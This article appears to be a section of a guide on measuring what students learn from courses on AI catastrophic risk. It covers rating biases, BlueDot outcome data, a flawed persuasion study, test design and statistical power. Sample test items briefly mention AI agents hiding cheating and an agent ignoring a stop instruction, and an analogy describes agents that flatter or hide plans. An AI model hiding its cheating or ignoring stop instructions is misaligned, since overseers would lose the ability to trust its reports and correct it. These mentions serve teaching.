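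The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes. Students could easily rate a fluent lecture on AI catastrophe above an hour of sorting claims in the same way, even if they learned less from it.

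Other studies have had similar results. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found no relationship between students' ratings of teaching and how much they learned. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of instructor-designed AI exercises with 7,200 students. The exercises raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations but did not detectably change satisfaction, so course ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

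People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI are no more reliable. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-assessment and a test. Correlations between parts of the two ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, and even the highest explains only about 6% of the differences in scores. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three other such comparisons and found a correlation of about 0.06, though this figure is tentative because all three came from one research programme.

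Training can also raise people's confidence without clearly raising their knowledge. The UK Government's *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* covers a course that prepared civil servants to teach evaluation methods. Their confidence in teaching the subject rose by about one point on a five-point scale relative to a control group. They also did slightly better on knowledge questions, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because they already knew a lot.

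Ratings are still useful for finding problems that students can see. Harvard's students rated the feedback on their work only 3.59, and several asked for clearer marking criteria. Those are good reasons to publish the criteria earlier, even if the rating doesn't show how much students learned.

### Careers and finished projects

BlueDot Impact has published more about its results than most providers. Its *2022 AI Alignment course impact* follows the 342 people who were offered places in 2022. About 18 already worked on AI safety when they were accepted, and by early 2024 the number was 123. Of the roughly 105 additional people, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot credits the course for most of their career changes. It says the course helped the other 85 contribute sooner or more effectively.

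This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because BlueDot looked up what people did. But its own staff judged what would have happened without the course, and there was no comparison group. Interest in AI grew greatly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so more applicants would probably have entered the field anyway. Careers are also the wrong measure for a course that aims at understanding, since a student can understand the argument well and choose an unrelated career.

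*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), a later BlueDot review, comes closer to measuring skill. Half the participants completed a project, and reviewers rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality. So about 28% of participants produced high-quality projects, up from roughly 15% in the previous course. This figure is useful to track if the standard for "high quality" stays the same.

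Better evaluations are rare. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 programmes, including BlueDot's, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She suggests comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar. One commenter objected that independent evaluators would need expertise in AI safety strategy, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk. That is a problem for programmes that promise to reduce the risk, but a teacher only needs to know whether students can reason about it, and a 20-minute test can show that.

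The Harvard course had far more applicants than places, so the staff could have drawn lots among the borderline applicants and later given the same reasoning test to those who got in and those who did not.

### Why a rise in concern is not evidence of learning

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study on persuading the public. One hundred Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risk, then said how the text had changed their concern about AI and their support for regulation. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and the rest came from a paid survey panel.

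One text compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, but others flatter the child or hide their plans. After reading it, 13 of about 25 people (52%) said they were moderately or much more concerned. With so few readers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 70%.

The study's design is a larger problem than its size. Wilson did not measure readers' concern beforehand, and instead asked them afterward how much it had changed. Most people can guess what answer a researcher expects after giving them a warning to read, and friends may give that answer to be kind. Wilson had no comparison group that read something unrelated. Wilson also misinterprets an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that reading produced a moderate shift in concern. That number measures how much the four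 texts differed from one another, not the effect of reading any of them, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Even a flawless version would have measured persuasion, because Wilson didn't ask what readers understood. Suppose a student reads the story about the child and decides that the chatbot on her phone is secretly plotting against her. She would count as a success on Wilson's scale because she is more concerned, even though she understands less than before. Another student would count as a failure if he became less worried because he had learned that Coxon and Hubinger don't consider current models an extinction threat.

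One-sided material can also raise concern by leaving things out. Wilson's text on expert opinion quotes only worried experts. A reader could finish it more concerned and wrongly believe that experts hardly disagree.

### A better test

A teacher can build a reasonable test from about 20 questions and give it before the first lesson and after the last. Zhang and colleagues wrote questions about realistic situations rather than definitions, and that approach works well here too.

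| Type | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A model has a 27-hour time horizon. What can it do? | Complete about half of the tasks that take skilled people 27 hours |
| Claim-sorting | "AI agents have tried to hide cheating." What kind of evidence is there? | People have observed it |
| Reasoning | A company's agent ignored a stop instruction in 1 of 500 tests. Does this show that people will lose control of AI? | No, but it shows that this agent can fail to stop |
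| Concern (no marks) | How worried are you about losing control of AI, from 0 to 10? | Any |

The claim-sorting questions should include examples the class hasn't discussed, so that students can't answer from memory. A good course might improve students' understanding without changing their average level of concern about AI risks, and measuring the two separately lets the teacher see whether both changed.

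Teachers can use an existing test to check basic knowledge of AI. Verí describes two. AICOS-S has 12 questions, and the median score among 2,131 German-speaking adults was 8. GLAT has 20 questions on generative AI, and its scores predicted students' performance on practical tasks better than their self-ratings did. Both tests cover AI in general, so teachers still have to write their own questions about speculative risk.

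Four precautions make the results easier to trust:

- **Two versions of the test.** Half the class takes version A first and half takes version B, then they swap. Otherwise students may improve because they remember the questions.
- **Blind marking.** The teacher removes names and dates from written answers and mixes the two sets before marking them.
- **A delayed follow-up.** Students take a short test again about eight weeks later. They may remember a vivid scenario long after they have forgotten that it was not a forecast.
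- **A comparison group.** A similar class takes both tests but has the lessons afterwards. Li and colleagues used this approach when they randomly chose which classes got the AI exercises at once and which waited a term.

The comparison group matters more than usual for this subject, because a student who took the first test in August 2026 and the second in October would have learned a lot about AI risk from the news alone.

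Students can also make a few forecasts at the start and end of the course, scored with the Brier rule, to show whether they have become less overconfident.

### What a class of 30 can detect

A teacher with a small class can detect only large changes. The table gives the smallest average gain that each design would detect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that scores on a 20-question test and individual gains both have a standard deviation of 4 points.

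| Design | Smallest gain it would usually detect | In questions |
|---|---|---|
| One class of 30, tested before and after | 0.53 standard deviations | About 2 |
| One class split into two groups of 15, compared on the final test | 1.06 standard deviations | About 4 |
| Two classes of 30, compared on the final test | 0.74 standard deviations | About 3 |

Most teaching improvements are smaller than this. Li and colleagues cite a median gain of 0.10 standard deviations in trials with school pupils and an average of 0.47 for active learning in university science courses. A study would need about 150 students in each group to detect their own result of 0.32, and almost 1,600 in each to detect 0.10. So the lessons may have worked even if a class of 30 shows no significant improvement.

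The before-and-after design looks the most sensitive, but it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the news or of practice with the test. Comparing two classes avoids that problem, but one class may have a better teacher or a worse time slot. A teacher who wants to compare two methods can copy the physics experiment by teaching a topic to each half of the class with a different method, then swapping the methods for the next topic. Every student experiences both methods, so differences between students affect the comparison much less.

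Results from single questions are even less certain. Suppose eight students switch from a wrong answer to the right one and two switch the other way. If students were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time, and a split of nine to one about 2% of the time.

Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. If nobody in a class of 30 reports losing sleep over a lesson on extinction, the true rate of sleep loss among similar students could still be almost 10%. One class is therefore poor evidence that the lesson is safe for anxious students.

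A teacher can spot mistakes that many students share from a single class. If 22 of 30 students still call a scenario a forecast in the last week, the teacher knows what to teach again without using statistics. To detect smaller effects, teachers can pool their results. Ten teachers with classes of 30 could all use the same test, with five chosen at random to teach the lessons a term later. Each group would have 150 students, though the teachers would need more if the classes differed much from one another.
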